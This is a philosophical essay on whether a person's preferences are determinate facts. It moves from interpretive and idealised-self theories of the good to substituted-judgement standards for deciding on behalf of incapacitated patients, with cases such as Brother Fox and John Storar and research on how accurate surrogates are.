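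### Is it only a way of looking?

Armstrong (2019), in *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, builds on Dennett but concludes, more sceptically, that having certain preferences "is not a fact about the world". He sees it as an interpretation we adopt for a purpose, in this case to find out what to satisfy. People instinctively interpret one another in similar ways, so they feel as if they are observing something. But the same instinct once led them to see gods in the weather. "Thor is angry" is a much more complex theory than electromagnetism, and it seems simple only to creatures who already have the machinery for understanding anger. Armstrong claims that a superintelligent machine could predict human behaviour perfectly, still conclude that people are fully rational, and "not be wrong".

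Dennett's test can't rule out opposite accounts of what a person wants. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that we can reverse both the preferences we attribute to her and the way we assume she pursues them, and the new description will still fit her behaviour and be hardly any longer. Suppose a diner always takes cake. If a short description were enough to make a pattern real, his preference for cake would be no more real than a preference for fruit that he always acts against.

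To exclude the second account, we have to say what we mean by a preference. For Dietrich and List, whom Guala quotes, the role of preferences is to motivate a person's actions. Something that always steers a man away from fruit doesn't play the role of a preference for fruit, whatever a theorist calls it. Armstrong could reply that this is one of the normative assumptions he was talking about, but any word needs some rule about what it applies to. Scientists had to settle what "temperature" meant before they could measure it, and this didn't make an object's temperature a matter of interpretation.

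The meaning of the word "preference" doesn't settle the case of a smoker who wants to quit. His craving motivates him when he lights a cigarette, and his resolve motivates him when he throws the packet away. People who know everything about him could still disagree about which is his preference, so Armstrong's scepticism is more convincing here.

In *The AI is the model* (2019), an essay about machines that learn what people value, Charlie Steiner argues that there is no one true level of abstraction at which to describe a person. An atom-by-atom description of the world contains neither a gym nor anyone who wants to go to one. To attribute that wish to Steiner, a machine must also represent the gym and the act of going there at a level of abstraction that fits the wish. He concludes that we shouldn't expect to extract human values as a separate object, because they make sense only within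 the machine's whole model.

This shows that wants appear only at some levels of description, but the same is true of gyms. It would matter more if descriptions at two levels supported opposite answers to the same question. An account of Charlie's evening might describe him as wanting to stay on the sofa, while an account of his year describes him as wanting to be fit. Both could be accurate, so a friend deciding whether to drag him out can't settle the question by asking which account is real.

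### Made up when asked

According to Penguin's summary of his 2018 book *The Mind is Flat*, the behavioural scientist Nick Chater denies that people have hidden depths and argues that they generate their motives and thoughts in the moment. That would leave an interpreter even less to find. In *Nick Chater's The Mind is Flat*, Jason Collins retells an example about an imaginary tiger. Someone who pictures a tiger may feel that she sees the whole animal, but if we ask her how the stripes run on its legs, she invents the answer on the spot. If preferences are like this, the guest who says that he prefers cake feels as if he is reporting a preference, but he had none to report until he spoke.

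Reviewers disagreed about how much of this to accept. Blackmore and Troscianko (2019), in *Out with folk psychology, in with what?*, loved at least the first part of the book, which argues that people are deluded about their perception, emotions and decisions. Bekinschtein (2018), in a review of *The Mind Is Flat*, liked the idea that people improvise their choices, but objected to the claim that they have no desires, motives or fears. These are separate claims, because something a person improvises can still be real.

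A preference can begin at a particular time, as promises and decisions do. If a woman promises at noon to drive her brother to the airport, she has made a promise, even though there was none in her mind that morning. Similarly, if a guest makes up his mind only when asked whether he wants cake or fruit, then looks forward to the cake and complains when fruit arrives, he now prefers cake on any plausible account of preference.

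The comparison doesn't show that every constructed preference lasts. Other people can hold the woman to her promise, but the guest's preference may disappear when the conversation moves on. Even if it lasts, nobody could have followed it before it existed, so the host can't claim to have honoured it if she served cake before he formed it.

The guest's answer may also be more definite than his feelings. Dennett, like the philosopher Paul Churchland, suggests that speech makes mental states look more precise than they are, because it uses discrete words to report processes that aren't discrete. The guest may like the icing and dread the size of the slice, but if asked which dessert he prefers, he will probably just say "cake" or "fruit".

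People at least treat their own values as something they can discover. In *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter*, John Wentworth and David Lorell (2024) propose that our brains treat reward signals as evidence about what we value. They compare this to watching a computer-generated video of an object that doesn't exist. A viewer can still predict that a shiny spot will be there later, or notice a scratch she had missed, because the images consistently show the same object. Similarly, someone who thinks he values power may find that he is too squeamish to step on others to get it. If he realises that he always would have been, then he was wrong about his values and they haven't changed.

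Wentworth and Lorell call values fictional in this sense, but their standard is close to Dennett's. They count values as "a thing" to the extent that one consistent valuation gives a compact description of the person's reward signals. They admit that the signals might not fit such a description, and that the sceptic would then be entirely correct. They also have to decide which signals to count. They treat a drug rush as interference, like a fault in the television, but a commenter pointed out that some people would say they like the drug. The two sides could agree about every signal and still disagree about what the person values, because they disagree about which signals count.

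Stories also have gaps. In the novels, Harry Potter wears glasses and is not a plumber, but nothing settles how many hairs he has on his head. A person's preferences could have gaps too and still be definite about many things.

### Using a model and honouring it

Others may know about a person's real preference only through a model, but they can still honour the preference itself. Dennett uses the example of a sailor off the coast of Maine to explain why an up-to-date nautical chart is more useful there than a road map of Kansas. In the same way, the sailor may know where the rocks are only from her chart, but she is trying to avoid the rocks themselves. If she saw one where the chart showed clear water, she would steer around it.

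A host can use a model of her guest in the same way. She respects him by using it, as long as something about him could show it to be wrong and she would then correct it. Suppose she has noted that he likes fruit, but he leaves his fruit and asks for cake. If she corrects her notes, she was trying to honour his preference all along, even though she brought the wrong dessert. But if she keeps bringing fruit because of what she wrote, she is following her notes instead of his preference.

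In *Figuring out what Alice wants*, Armstrong argues that machines should learn the assumptions people use to interpret one another, because human values "don't exist in the world" and so can't simply be learned. A commenter rejected any machine that would treat someone as having certain values "just because my current models imply" it, since those models might rest on bad information or incoherent philosophy. Armstrong replied that he was looking for the ways people picture situations to themselves and label some outcomes as better than others. He grants that treating these labels as preferences takes a further assumption. But the labels belong to the person whose preferences are in question, so a model of them can be wrong.

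The existence version threatens this proviso, because if the guest has no preference between cake and fruit, no fact about him could show that a model ranks them in the wrong order. But the model can still misrepresent him by giving him a ranking he doesn't have. A better model would leave that pair unranked. The proviso would fail completely only if he had no preferences about anything, and the evidence about reversals and circular choices doesn't show that.

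### What every good interpretation agrees on

The philosopher Joseph Raz argued that the lack of a preference needn't come from ignorance or confusion. Someone choosing between careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist may be like the person torn between oatmeal and pancakes. Neither option is better, but they aren't equally good either, because a small improvement to one wouldn't make it the better choice. Raz called such options incommensurable, meaning that they can't be compared.

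Ruth Chang agrees that options can be related in this way, but denies that they must be incomparable. Mozart and Michelangelo are hard to rank for creativity, but Mozart was clearly more creative than a dreadful sculptor. We could imagine a series of sculptors from the dreadful one to Michelangelo, each slightly better than the last, and it would be strange if one small step suddenly made a comparison with Mozart impossible. She therefore thinks two options can be "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. Raz and Chang are discussing the value of options, but preferences can have the same structure. Whichever of them is right, someone choosing between two such options for another person has no ranking of that person's to follow.

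One way to find out which of a person's preferences are settled is to consider every admissible interpretation, meaning every one that fits her well enough, and count only what they agree on:

x ranks above y if and only if every admissible interpretation ranks x above y.

Bernheim and Rangel's ranking is similarly cautious, but it compares choices rather than interpretations. The rule that compares interpretations produces a transitive ranking if every admissible interpretation is transitive, though it may leave some pairs of options unranked.

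Guala describes a buyer who compares three cars by comfort, speed and price. We can add some invented scores out of ten, where a higher score for price means a cheaper car:

| Car | Comfort | Speed | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 9 | 6 | 3 |
| Y | 6 | 3 | 9 |
| Z | 3 | 9 | 6 |

Suppose that everything the buyer says and does suggests that speed has 10 per cent of the weight in her decisions. She cares more about comfort and price, but has never settled how much of one she would give up for the other. Any interpretation that gives comfort between 40 and 70 per cent, and price the rest, fits her equally well. At the two ends of this range, the cars' weighted scores are:

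| Car | Comfort 40%, speed 10%, price 50% | Comfort 70%, speed 10%, price 20% |
|---|---|---|
| X | 5.7 | 7.5 |
| Y | 7.2 | 6.3 |
| Z | 5.1 | 4.2 |

The scores change at a steady rate between the two columns, so a car that scores higher than another in both columns also scores higher everywhere in between. X and Y both score higher than Z on every admissible interpretation, so she prefers either of them to Z. But Y scores higher than X in one column and lower in the other, so she has no settled preference between those two. The facts about her don't support a salesman's claim that she really prefers X.

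X and Y aren't tied either. If a discount raises X's price score from 3 to 4, its weighted scores become 6.2 and 7.7. The discounted X beats the original X on every interpretation but still doesn't beat Y on all of them. If a larger discount raises the price score to 7, X's weighted scores become 7.7 and 8.3, and she prefers X to Y on every interpretation.

Guala's buyer avoids weighing these features by choosing whichever car is better in more respects. Like Thoma's flat-hunter, she ends up choosing in a circle, with X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X. Given the scores above, choosing Z over X looks like a mistake by her own standards, since every admissible weighting favours X. Choosing X over Y is not a mistake, but it doesn't reveal a preference she already had. If she saw all the scores and still insisted on Z over X, the salesman should question his weightings before concluding that she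 was mistaken.

The rule's results depend on which interpretations we admit. If we admitted one on which the buyer wants the opposite of everything she seems to want, no ranking would hold on every interpretation. Even without it, we would need a reason to narrow the range of weights. If comfort had at least 60 per cent of the weight, X would beat Y on every interpretation. The salesman could justify that minimum if he learned that the buyer regularly pays a lot extra for comfort. But if he narrows the range because he wants to sell X, he is attributing his own preference to her.

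## Would a better-informed version of the person settle the matter?

The salesman could grant that the buyer has no settled preference between X and Y, but claim that she would prefer X if she knew as much about cars as he does. He would then be appealing to her idealised self, a hypothetical version of her with full information and sound reasoning. Many philosophers have held that a person's good is whatever such a self would want for her. If they are right, there can be a fact about what is best for her even when her actual preferences conflict. For example, a patient's view of an operation might depend on whether she is told the survival rate or the death rate. Her idealised self might still have a single view, because it would know that both rates describe the same odds.

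### Wanting with full information

Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, credits John Stuart Mill with helping to inspire the idea of consulting a better-informed version of the person. On Mill's test, if a person fully acquainted with two options prefers one for its own sake, leaving morality aside, that option is better for her. Later versions differ over what the idealised self knows. Murphy (1999) points out that Richard Brandt gives it only established facts, while Peter Railton gives it full and vivid information about the person and her circumstances. Railton also differs in equating a person's good with what her idealised self would want her actual self to want. For example, a tourist who knew every street would have no use for a map, but he would want his lost self to want one.

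In Railton's example, Lonnie feels ill and wants milk, though clear liquids would help him more. An informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to want clear liquids, so they are good for him whatever he thinks. Railton believes such facts can influence people who don't know them. If Lonnie happens to drink clear liquids and feels better, he may want them the next time he is ill, perhaps without knowing why.

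Information can remove a desire or add one. Sobel describes a woman who desperately wants to marry her high school sweetheart and doesn't know they are incompatible. He also imagines having no wish to eat pineapple, though he would love it if he tried some. In both cases, the informed desire seems a better guide to the person's good than the actual one.

But the idealised self's preferences are not yet the actual person's. Lonnie still prefers milk. A friend who brings him water can claim to respect what Lonnie wants only because Lonnie also wants to get well and the water will help. If the water served no aim Lonnie already had, the friend would be acting out of care for him, in Grill's sense, rather than respect for his preferences.

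The philosopher David Enoch doubts that these theories have any good reason to idealise. He compares a person's desires to a watch. We change a watch's batteries because we want it to show the right time, which doesn't depend on the watch. If the time were whatever the watch showed, there would be no point in improving the watch. Similarly, if a person's desires make things good for her, it is unclear why we should improve those desires.

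Sobel answers that information gives the person a more accurate idea of what she is choosing. A man who wants to find out which ice cream he likes best might clean his palate between flavours and make sure he is equally hungry for each. These precautions make sense even if his liking a flavour is the only thing that makes it his favourite. Sobel's reply explains why someone who thinks desires create value might still prefer informed ones.

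One could also accept Enoch's comparison and say that the idealised self only detects what is good. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, reports that James Griffin thinks it reasonable to desire only what is desirable, valuable or good. On that view, if two idealised versions of a person disagreed, at least one might be wrong. But the original attraction of consulting an improved version of the person was that her desires would settle what is good for her, and on this view they no longer would.

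### One adviser for many lives

Ice-cream tasters also change the order of the flavours, so that a lingering taste doesn't always spoil the same one. This precaution is much harder to take with lives. Rosati (1995), in *Full Information Accounts of the Good*, starts from the common thought that we could judge our options well if we had enough information about all of them at once. She doubts that one person could take in every life they might lead from a single point of view. Sobel, who defends idealisation against Enoch, had himself raised similar doubts in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994).

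One problem is that knowing about one life can change what another is like. A woman who has never left her village may be content partly because she has never compared it with anywhere else. An adviser who remembered living in Paris couldn't feel that contentment. If we took away the adviser's memories of Paris, she could feel it, but then she couldn't compare the two places. She might write down a score after each life and compare the scores later, but an eight for village life might not mean the same thing as an eight for life in Paris.

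Even when a person can hold two options in mind together, comparing them may distort her judgement of either one. *Preference Ordering and the Epistemic Peril of Comparison* (Jian, 2025) draws on psychological experiments showing that contrast can distort a person's judgement of an option, and that the contrast sometimes comes from the option she is comparing it with.

The order in which someone experiences different lives may also change what she cares about. Suppose Nora could become a barrister, a village vet or a filing clerk. She cares about excitement and calm, and at first weights them equally. The barrister's life scores 8 out of 10 for excitement and 2 for calm, the vet's scores 2 and 8, and the clerk's scores 2 for both. Her idealised self experiences each life vividly, one after another, and remembers them all.

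Suppose sampling the barrister's life moves the weight she gives to excitement halfway towards 100 per cent, and sampling the vet's life moves it halfway towards zero. Sampling the clerk's life doesn't change it. If she samples the barrister's life first, the weight on excitement rises from 50 to 75 per cent, then falls to 37.5 after the vet's. In the opposite order, it falls to 25 per cent and then rises to 62.5.

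| Order of experience | Final weight on excitement | Barrister's score | Vet's score | Clerk's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barrister, then vet | 37.5% | 4.25 | 5.75 | 2 |
| Vet, then barrister | 62.5% | 5.75 | 4.25 | 2 |

The two idealised Noras have had the same experiences and make no mistakes in reasoning, but one thinks it best to be a vet and the other a barrister. Repeating the experiences wouldn't settle the disagreement. If she kept alternating between the two lives, the weight she gives excitement would eventually swing between one third and two thirds, and she would always favour the life she had just sampled.

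We could average over the two orders, which would give excitement and calm equal weight again and leave the barrister's and vet's lives tied at 5. But averaging is a further choice about how to idealise her, and full information doesn't require us to give every order equal weight. With ten lives there would be 3,628,800 orders to average over.

The example only shows what could happen. Real people's values may change less, or change in the same way whatever the order. But anyone who claims that full information would lead a person to one verdict needs a reason to think so.

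Loeb (1995) thinks that full-information theories have survived so much criticism because they appeal to two powerful intuitions. Roughly, one is that a person's good should be able to motivate her, and the other is that she should be a better judge of it the more she knows. He argues that no single theory can adequately capture both. Nora's case suggests why they might conflict. As she samples more lives, she learns more about them, but her motives may become less like those she started with. And because full information can leave her with more than one set of motives, we can't use it to decide which set should count.

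### Why listen to her?

Even if all Nora's idealised selves agreed, she might wonder why their advice should matter to her. According to Norlin's (1995) review of Rosati's paper, Rosati argues that a person's good must connect with what that person cares about. *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good* describes a similar intuition behind desire-based theories, that we shouldn't judge a person's life by goals completely alien to her own.

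A fully informed version of a person could be very unlike her. Suppose Nora's idealised self has sampled a thousand lives and urges her to spend hers on an art form whose appeal she can't understand. This adviser may have discovered something wonderful, or may just have acquired different tastes. If Nora went through the same experiences, she would agree with the advice in either case, so her agreement wouldn't show which had happened.

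Rosati also objects that full-information theories identify a person with her current motives, so they can't properly address questions about what kind of person to be. A person's ideal of herself may conflict with those motives. Beaulieu (1997), in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, replies that we can count such ideals among her motives. If Nora wants to be braver than she is, her idealised self can take that wish into account. But her idealised self then inherits the conflict between that wish and her other motives. If Nora also wants a quiet life, information alone may not be enough to decide which wish to give up.

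Zhuang (2025), in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, argues that Railton can't explain why the idealised self's wishes should guide the actual person without giving up something else Railton wants to keep. In Zhuang's example, David is miserable in a foreign country and wants to turn on the radio, though it has only boring news. He doesn't know there is a music festival near his flat. In Railton's own example, clear liquids are good for Lonnie because they improve his health, but music is supposed to be good for David in itself, so we can't explain its value by pointing to a further aim.

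Zhuang argues that the theory has a problem whether or not we can tell if an informed David would want him to go. If we can't tell, what is good for David seems to depend on what David thinks is good for him, and the theory may be circular. If we can tell because David already loves music, the value of music depends on his present state of mind, though Railton wanted facts about a person's good to be independent of it. This explanation would also leave out people who come to love music only after they first hear it. If we can tell because an informed David would love music, the actual David may still feel nothing for it, and Zhuang doesn't see how the informed David's tastes give the actual David a reason to go.

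Not knowing what an informed David would want doesn't make the theory circular. There could still be a fact about it, just as a patient can have a preference that nobody else knows about. Zhuang anticipates this reply and says the theory would still rest on personal desires it leaves unexplained. But any theory that explains a person's good by her desires must take some desires as given, and it is circular only if it also explains those desires by what is good for her.

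Railton's wording also helps if the actual David doesn't care for music. An informed David who loved music could still know that the actual David would be bored at the festival, and so might want the actual David to want something else. If the actual David would enjoy the festival once he got there, he is like Sobel before he tries pineapple. Zhuang's objection has more force if David would love music only after years of study that changed what he cared about. Someone would then have to decide how much of that change to include in the idealisation, because calling the result "informed" doesn't settle that.

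### Choosing how to idealise

SuperReasoner, the imagined being with unlimited information and self-control, could still be unable to rank cake and fruit. An idealised self with conflicting values needs some way to resolve the conflict, and different ways may produce different idealised selves. One way is a rule for when to give up a strong feeling about a particular case in favour of a simpler principle.

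It is unclear whether one procedure for idealising a person is best whatever anyone's attitudes are. Imagining each option vividly seems a fairly neutral requirement. But many philosophers also want the idealised self to be calm, empathetic or unbiased, and it is less clear why she should be calm instead of passionate. Scientists can defend a method by showing that it tends to reach the truth, but an idealising procedure is supposed to make its own result correct, so we have no independent correct answer to check it against.

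Nora's own attitudes could determine the procedure instead. That would give her some control, but she may be as divided about procedures as she is about careers, trusting her cool judgement at work and her gut feelings at home. Even if she isn't, we would need to explain why her wish about how to decide should outrank her wish for a particular life. She could also be mistaken about procedures. If she wanted to consult a single fortune-teller and ignore everything else, we would probably say that she would change her mind if she knew more.

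But this means asking her idealised self which procedure to use, and we need a procedure to work out what that self thinks. If we required only that the resulting self approve of the procedure, far too many procedures would pass. Whether Nora samples the vet's life last or the barrister's, she can approve of the order she followed because it led her to the life she now thinks best. Successful brainwashing would also pass if it left its victims grateful.

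A further difficulty arises if Nora believes the theory and thinks she should do whatever she would do with full information. Suppose she then acquires full information. According to the theory, she should do what someone with full information would do, but she is now that person, and she hasn't decided. A theory based on desires may avoid this loop, since she might just find that she wants to be a vet. But if she wants both lives, she has to choose between them herself, and she can't do that by predicting what she will choose. So we can't learn everything we hoped to from the idealised self.

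### Living with several ideal selves

These problems would matter less if most reasonable procedures gave the same answer. Perhaps they do, but nobody has been able to run them. A more cautious reply is to count only what all reasonable idealisations agree on, as with the weightings that fit the car buyer. Both idealised Noras rank the clerk's life last, so by their shared standard Nora would be making a mistake if she chose it over the other two.

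This reply preserves some facts about what is good for her, but those facts don't determine whether she should be a barrister or a vet, which may be why she wanted advice. Like the car buyer's ranking, the reply also depends on which versions of the person we count as reasonable.

We could try to get a full answer by letting the ideal selves vote. Suppose there are three of them, equally well informed, and the clerk's job has given way to a teacher's:

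| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal self 1 | Barrister | Vet | Teacher |
| Ideal self 2 | Vet | Teacher | Barrister |
| Ideal self 3 | Teacher | Barrister | Vet |

Two of the three prefer barrister to vet, two prefer vet to teacher, and two prefer teacher to barrister. So the majority's preferences run in a circle, a possibility that the Marquis de Condorcet described in 1785. Another voting rule might break the circle, but someone would have to choose the rule. Nora might also find it hard to care about the result of a complicated vote among hypothetical people.

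Another proposal is that Nora should imagine seeing all her possible ideal selves, choose the one she would like to become, and do what that self would want her to do. Like a trustee, that self may overrule her present wishes, but it has authority only because she appointed it. A medical student makes a similar choice when she asks which of the surgeons and family doctors she knows she would like to resemble.

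Nora can have the final say even though she was idealised because she is badly informed. Each candidate is already informed and coherent, so whichever she appoints, its advice won't rest on a factual error. The candidates are also equally ideal, so she isn't overruling better judgement when she picks one. Because she has chosen her adviser, the proposal avoids some of the alienation in the earlier theories.

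The drawback is that Nora's choice has to be definite. Her ideal selves would have to appear before her in some order, and if she would pick whichever came first, she would be like the guest at the dessert counter. She can settle the matter by actually choosing, but her choice would help to make one life the right one for her, so nobody could have discovered the answer beforehand. This doesn't help someone who wants to know what to do for her before she has chosen.

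The most modest reply is to treat idealised selves as advisers with no final authority. Nora can ask what she would think after a year in court, or if she were less tired, and give the answer as much weight as she likes. Even if every procedure led to the same idealised self, she could reject it, for instance because it had become cruel. This fits how people use such thought experiments and doesn't require a single correct procedure. But it gives up the original idea that the idealised self's preferences determine what is good for her, so she still has to decide what to do with the advice.

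### When somebody else does the idealising

Suppose a careers adviser wants to respect Nora's preferences, so he asks what she would want with full information. He imagines her trying the barrister's life and then the vet's, and tells her that she really wants to be a vet. A colleague who imagined the opposite order would tell her that she really wants to be a barrister, and neither would have made a factual mistake. On this question, the idealised Nora is another proxy model, and the answer depends on the order in which its builder imagines her trying the two lives.

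Such a model is also hard to check. Sobel mentions a common complaint that nobody could know much about what a highly idealised person would want. He uses it to defend philosophers against the charge of rigging their theories, since anyone who wanted particular answers would be unlikely to choose a procedure whose results are so hard to know. That defence is fair, but the same difficulty should worry Nora, because her adviser can attribute almost anything to her idealised self with little risk of being proved wrong.

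He would have a stronger case if he told her not to become a clerk, since both orders give that result. Lonnie's friend also has a stronger case when he says that Lonnie would want clear liquids if he knew what they did, because Lonnie can confirm this once he hears the facts. If Lonnie answers that he already knew, and wants milk because it reminds him of home, his friend learns that he was wrong about what an informed Lonnie would want.

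It matters whether Nora endorses the procedure. Suppose she tells the adviser, before either of them knows the result, to imagine her trying the two lives in whichever order he thinks more natural and to apply for the job that comes out ahead. If he does, he honours her actual preference about how to decide. The result still doesn't reveal a preference between the jobs that she had all along, but it deserves some respect because she authorised the way of reaching it, much as Savage's revised choices counted because he had accepted the theory himself.

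Her endorsement counts for more if she gives it in advance than if she gives it only afterwards, because each order produces a Nora who can approve of it. Even in advance, though, she may not have foreseen where the procedure would lead. If she hears that she is to be a vet and recoils, her reaction may show that she cares about something the procedure left out. An adviser who held her to the agreement anyway would need a reason to put her earlier preference about procedures above her present preference about jobs. While she can still speak, he can ask her whether she wants to go on.

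## What is respected when others decide for a patient who cannot?

Nora's adviser can check his guesses by asking her, but doctors and relatives often have to decide for patients who are unconscious, heavily sedated or too confused to answer. Under a common rule called substituted judgement, the surrogate (the person deciding for the patient) should decide as the patient would if she were competent. A patient is competent if she can understand and weigh a decision well enough for others to leave it to her.

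Broström (2007), in *The Substituted Judgment Standard*, compares substituted judgement with two other rules. Under the best-interests standard, the surrogate does whatever is best for the patient. Under the other rule, the surrogate carries out a decision the patient made in advance, for example in a living will. Few people have written a living will, and nobody can foresee every illness, so surrogates often must choose between substituted judgement and best interests. The usual view is that substituted judgement is better, because it seems to protect a patient's autonomy after she can no longer exercise it. Broström compares the rule, understood this way, to a prosthesis.

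The rule goes back to 19th-century cases about the property of people whom the law called lunatics. A relative would ask for some of the lunatic's surplus income, which the law did not let a court simply give away. So courts asked whether the owner would have given the money if he had been of sound mind. Sometimes they answered by considering what any reasonable person would do, so a court could decide in someone's name while knowing almost nothing about what he wanted. Courts later asked the same question about people who had never been competent, and eventually used it to decide about organ donation, sterilisation and medical treatment.

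### Brother Fox's respirator

Most clinical ethicists have asked what a patient would say "if we could talk to them right now", according to *Substituted Judgment and Uncomfortable Truths* (Moore, Blumenthal-Barby and Nelson, 2025). This question can have more than one answer even when the patient's views are well known.

In 1979 Joseph Fox, an 83-year-old member of a Catholic order, suffered massive brain damage during a routine hernia operation. A respirator kept him alive, and his doctors saw no chance of recovery. His friend Father Eichner asked a court for authority to have the respirator removed. Fox had left no living will, but he had talked about Karen Quinlan, a young woman in a similar condition whose father had won the right to have her respirator disconnected. Fox had agreed with Pope Pius XII that doctors may withdraw a respirator only if the patient is "deeply unconscious" and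 "completely hopeless".

The judge concluded that a competent Fox would have the respirator removed. Nagasawa, in *Proxy Consent and Counterfactuals*, recounts an objection by the philosopher Edward Wierenga. If Fox could consent, he would be conscious, and his condition would not be completely hopeless. Removing the respirator would then be wrong by Fox's own stated view.

The court in Quinlan's case asked what she would want if she became lucid for a moment, knowing that she would soon relapse. Wierenga thinks this version fails for Fox too. A man who had just woken by a miracle might beg his doctors to leave the respirator on in case the miracle lasted, and nothing Fox had said covers that situation.

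Nagasawa repairs the test by separating the Fox who judges from the Fox whose treatment is in question. We imagine a conscious Fox in another possible world, considering the actual world, where he lies unconscious. We then ask whether the conscious Fox would agree to end treatment in the actual world. Deborah Barnbaum had proposed a similar repair in *Interpreting surrogate consent using counterfactuals*.

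| What we imagine | What Fox would probably say |
|---|---|
| He is well enough to give consent | Keep the respirator |
| He is lucid for a moment and will soon relapse | Unclear |
| He is conscious and judging what should happen to his unconscious self | Remove the respirator |

The last question gives the right answer because Fox, while conscious, had already thought about what should happen to someone who was not. The test leads back to a preference he really had, which his friends could have reported without imagining any other world. Johansson and Broström's *Counterfactual reasoning in surrogate decision making* (2009) accepts that appealing to possible worlds may avoid the logical problem, but argues that these repairs are made with too little understanding of why substituted judgement is supposed to matter morally.

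John Storar had no such preference to report. He was 52, had a profound intellectual disability and a mental age of about 18 months, and was dying of bladder cancer. His mother, who visited him almost every day, asked a court to stop his blood transfusions. The trial judge agreed with her that stopping them would be "Storar's preference were he able to make a decision".

Nagasawa answers that nobody can tell what Storar would have decided. Storar had never made a reasoned decision, and we have no idea what else would be different about him if he could. A possible world where a competent Storar stops the transfusions might be just as close to ours as one where he continues them. On the philosopher David Lewis's theory, a claim about what someone would do is true only if it holds in all the closest worlds. If the two worlds are tied for closest, the claims that Storar would have stopped the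 transfusions and that he would have continued them are both false. The New York Court of Appeals also called the question of what he would have decided unrealistic, quoting an expert who compared it to asking whether it would be winter if it snowed all summer.

The existence version of the argument is very plausible in Storar's case, but only for the decision he could not consider. He could presumably still dislike pain and enjoy his mother's company, and his carers could respect those preferences without imagining what he would want if he were competent.

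### How much of the patient to change

Most patients are between Fox and Storar, because they were once competent but never thought about the decision that others now face. Broström, Johansson and Nielsen (2007), in *What the patient would have decided*, argue that substituted judgement, as people usually state it, has no determinate content because it does not specify how competent we should imagine the patient to be, or what outlook and circumstances we should give her.

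*The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a patient with a morbid fear of needles. Suppose she is now unconscious and needs a drug through a drip. If we imagine her awake with her fear intact, she refuses. If we remove the fear because it distorts her judgement, she accepts. If we keep the fear but have her decide about her unconscious body, as in Nagasawa's test, she may accept because she won't feel the needle, or she may still find the thought unbearable. Knowing more about her won't tell us which version to consult, because it is unclear what we should change about her when we ask what she would choose "if she were competent".

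Earp and colleagues would set the fear aside. They agree with a critic, Schwan, that treatment should fit the patient's deeper values, even if panic or weakness of will would have led her to choose something else. This form of preference purification works well if she regarded her phobia as an affliction and wanted to live. But doctors often have to accept a competent patient's refusal even when they think she is refusing out of fear. A surrogate who discounts the fear may therefore consent to treatment that she would have successfully refused, and though he may be right to do so, he is no longer deciding as she would have.

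Others have proposed similar amendments to the standard. In 2015 John Phillips and David Wendler proposed the "endorsed life" approach, in which surrogates consider what kind of life the patient endorsed while competent and choose the treatment that fits it best. The philosopher Daniel Brudney has argued that surrogates should aim at authenticity, or being true to who the patient is, since an unconscious patient can't exercise autonomy. Broström describes a "continuer view", on which the surrogate writes the last chapter of the patient's life story so that it fits the earlier ones. In 2008 the physicians Alexia Torke, Caleb Alexander and John Lantos went further, arguing that the evidence against substituted judgement was strong enough to justify looking for other approaches, such as a best-interests standard based on community norms, or attention to the patient's story and dignity.

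The endorsed life approach has the advantage that a patient's values are facts about her past, so nobody has to choose which imaginary patient to consult. But her values may not settle the decision. A woman may have valued both her independence and her time with her children, and never asked herself how much of one she would give up for the other. If a treatment would give her another year in which she depended on others for everything, a surrogate could cite the life she endorsed as a reason to accept it or to refuse it. As with the car buyer, the facts about her rule out some choices but leave others open.

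### How often surrogates are right

Researchers usually test how well surrogates know patients' wishes by asking competent people what treatment they would want in hypothetical situations, and asking their surrogates to predict the answers. In 2006 David Shalowitz, Elizabeth Garrett-Mayer and David Wendler reviewed 16 such studies, with 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates in total, and found that the surrogates were right 68 per cent of the time. *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025) cites the review for the claim that accuracy rarely exceeds 68 per cent, but that figure is an average, and surrogates can do better or worse on particular questions.

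Average accuracy is also hard to interpret without knowing how hard the questions were. If three-quarters of people would refuse a treatment, a stranger can score 75 per cent by predicting that everyone will refuse.

Surrogates' accuracy scores also depend on how researchers count "unsure" answers. Johansson and Broström found that a significant number of studies treat "unsure" as a prediction that the patient would want treatment, because doctors normally treat unless someone refuses. Suppose that out of 100 surrogates, 50 predict correctly, 20 predict wrongly and 30 are unsure. If 24 of the 30 unsure surrogates' patients want treatment, this method gives the whole group a score of 74 per cent. If only nine do, the score falls to 59 per cent, although the unsure surrogates made no prediction in either case.

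Surrogates are often wrong about what the patient would have chosen. Broström argues that this does not rule out substituted judgement, because a rule can be the right way to judge decisions without being a good way to make them. Perhaps the right decision is the one the patient would have made, but surrogates would reach it more often if we told them to do something else, such as choose what they would want for themselves. Johansson and Broström's *Empirical fallacies in the debate on substituted judgment* (2014) considers three objections based on empirical research and concludes that none is a reason to abandon the standard.

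### How steady patients' own answers are

These studies treat competent people's answers about imagined illnesses as correct. Earp and colleagues think this is the best standard available, because nobody can verify a prediction about a patient who has lost capacity. She may have left no record of her wishes, and if she dies, she can't confirm the decision. If she recovers, her illness may have changed her mind. Earp and colleagues suggest also studying people who are close to losing capacity and interviewing them again if they recover.

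But people don't always give the same answer twice. In 2014 Catherine Auriemma and colleagues reviewed research on whether people's wishes about end-of-life care stay the same over time. In 17 of the 24 studies with usable figures, more than 70 per cent of the wishes did. Wishes were generally more stable among hospital patients and seriously ill outpatients than among older people without a serious illness, as we would expect if experience helps to settle a preference. Wishes to forgo treatment also tended to be more stable than wishes to receive it.

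Nobody can reliably predict answers that vary at random, so a person's inconsistency limits how accurately a proxy can predict their answers. Suppose a researcher asks a patient 100 yes-or-no questions about treatment and repeats them a month later. The patient gives the same answer both times to 80 of them. This could happen in at least two ways.

In the first case, she has a settled view on 60 questions and answers the other 40 as if by tossing a coin. She repeats all 60 settled answers and, by chance, about 20 of the others, or about 80 in all. A proxy who knew her perfectly would get the 60 settled questions right and about half of the rest, so he would also score about 80 per cent.

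In the second, she leans one way on every question but slips 11 per cent of the time. She gives the same answer twice if she slips on neither occasion or on both, and the probability of that is

0.89² + 0.11² ≈ 0.80.

A proxy who knew how she leaned would match 89 per cent of her answers, which is more than she matches herself.

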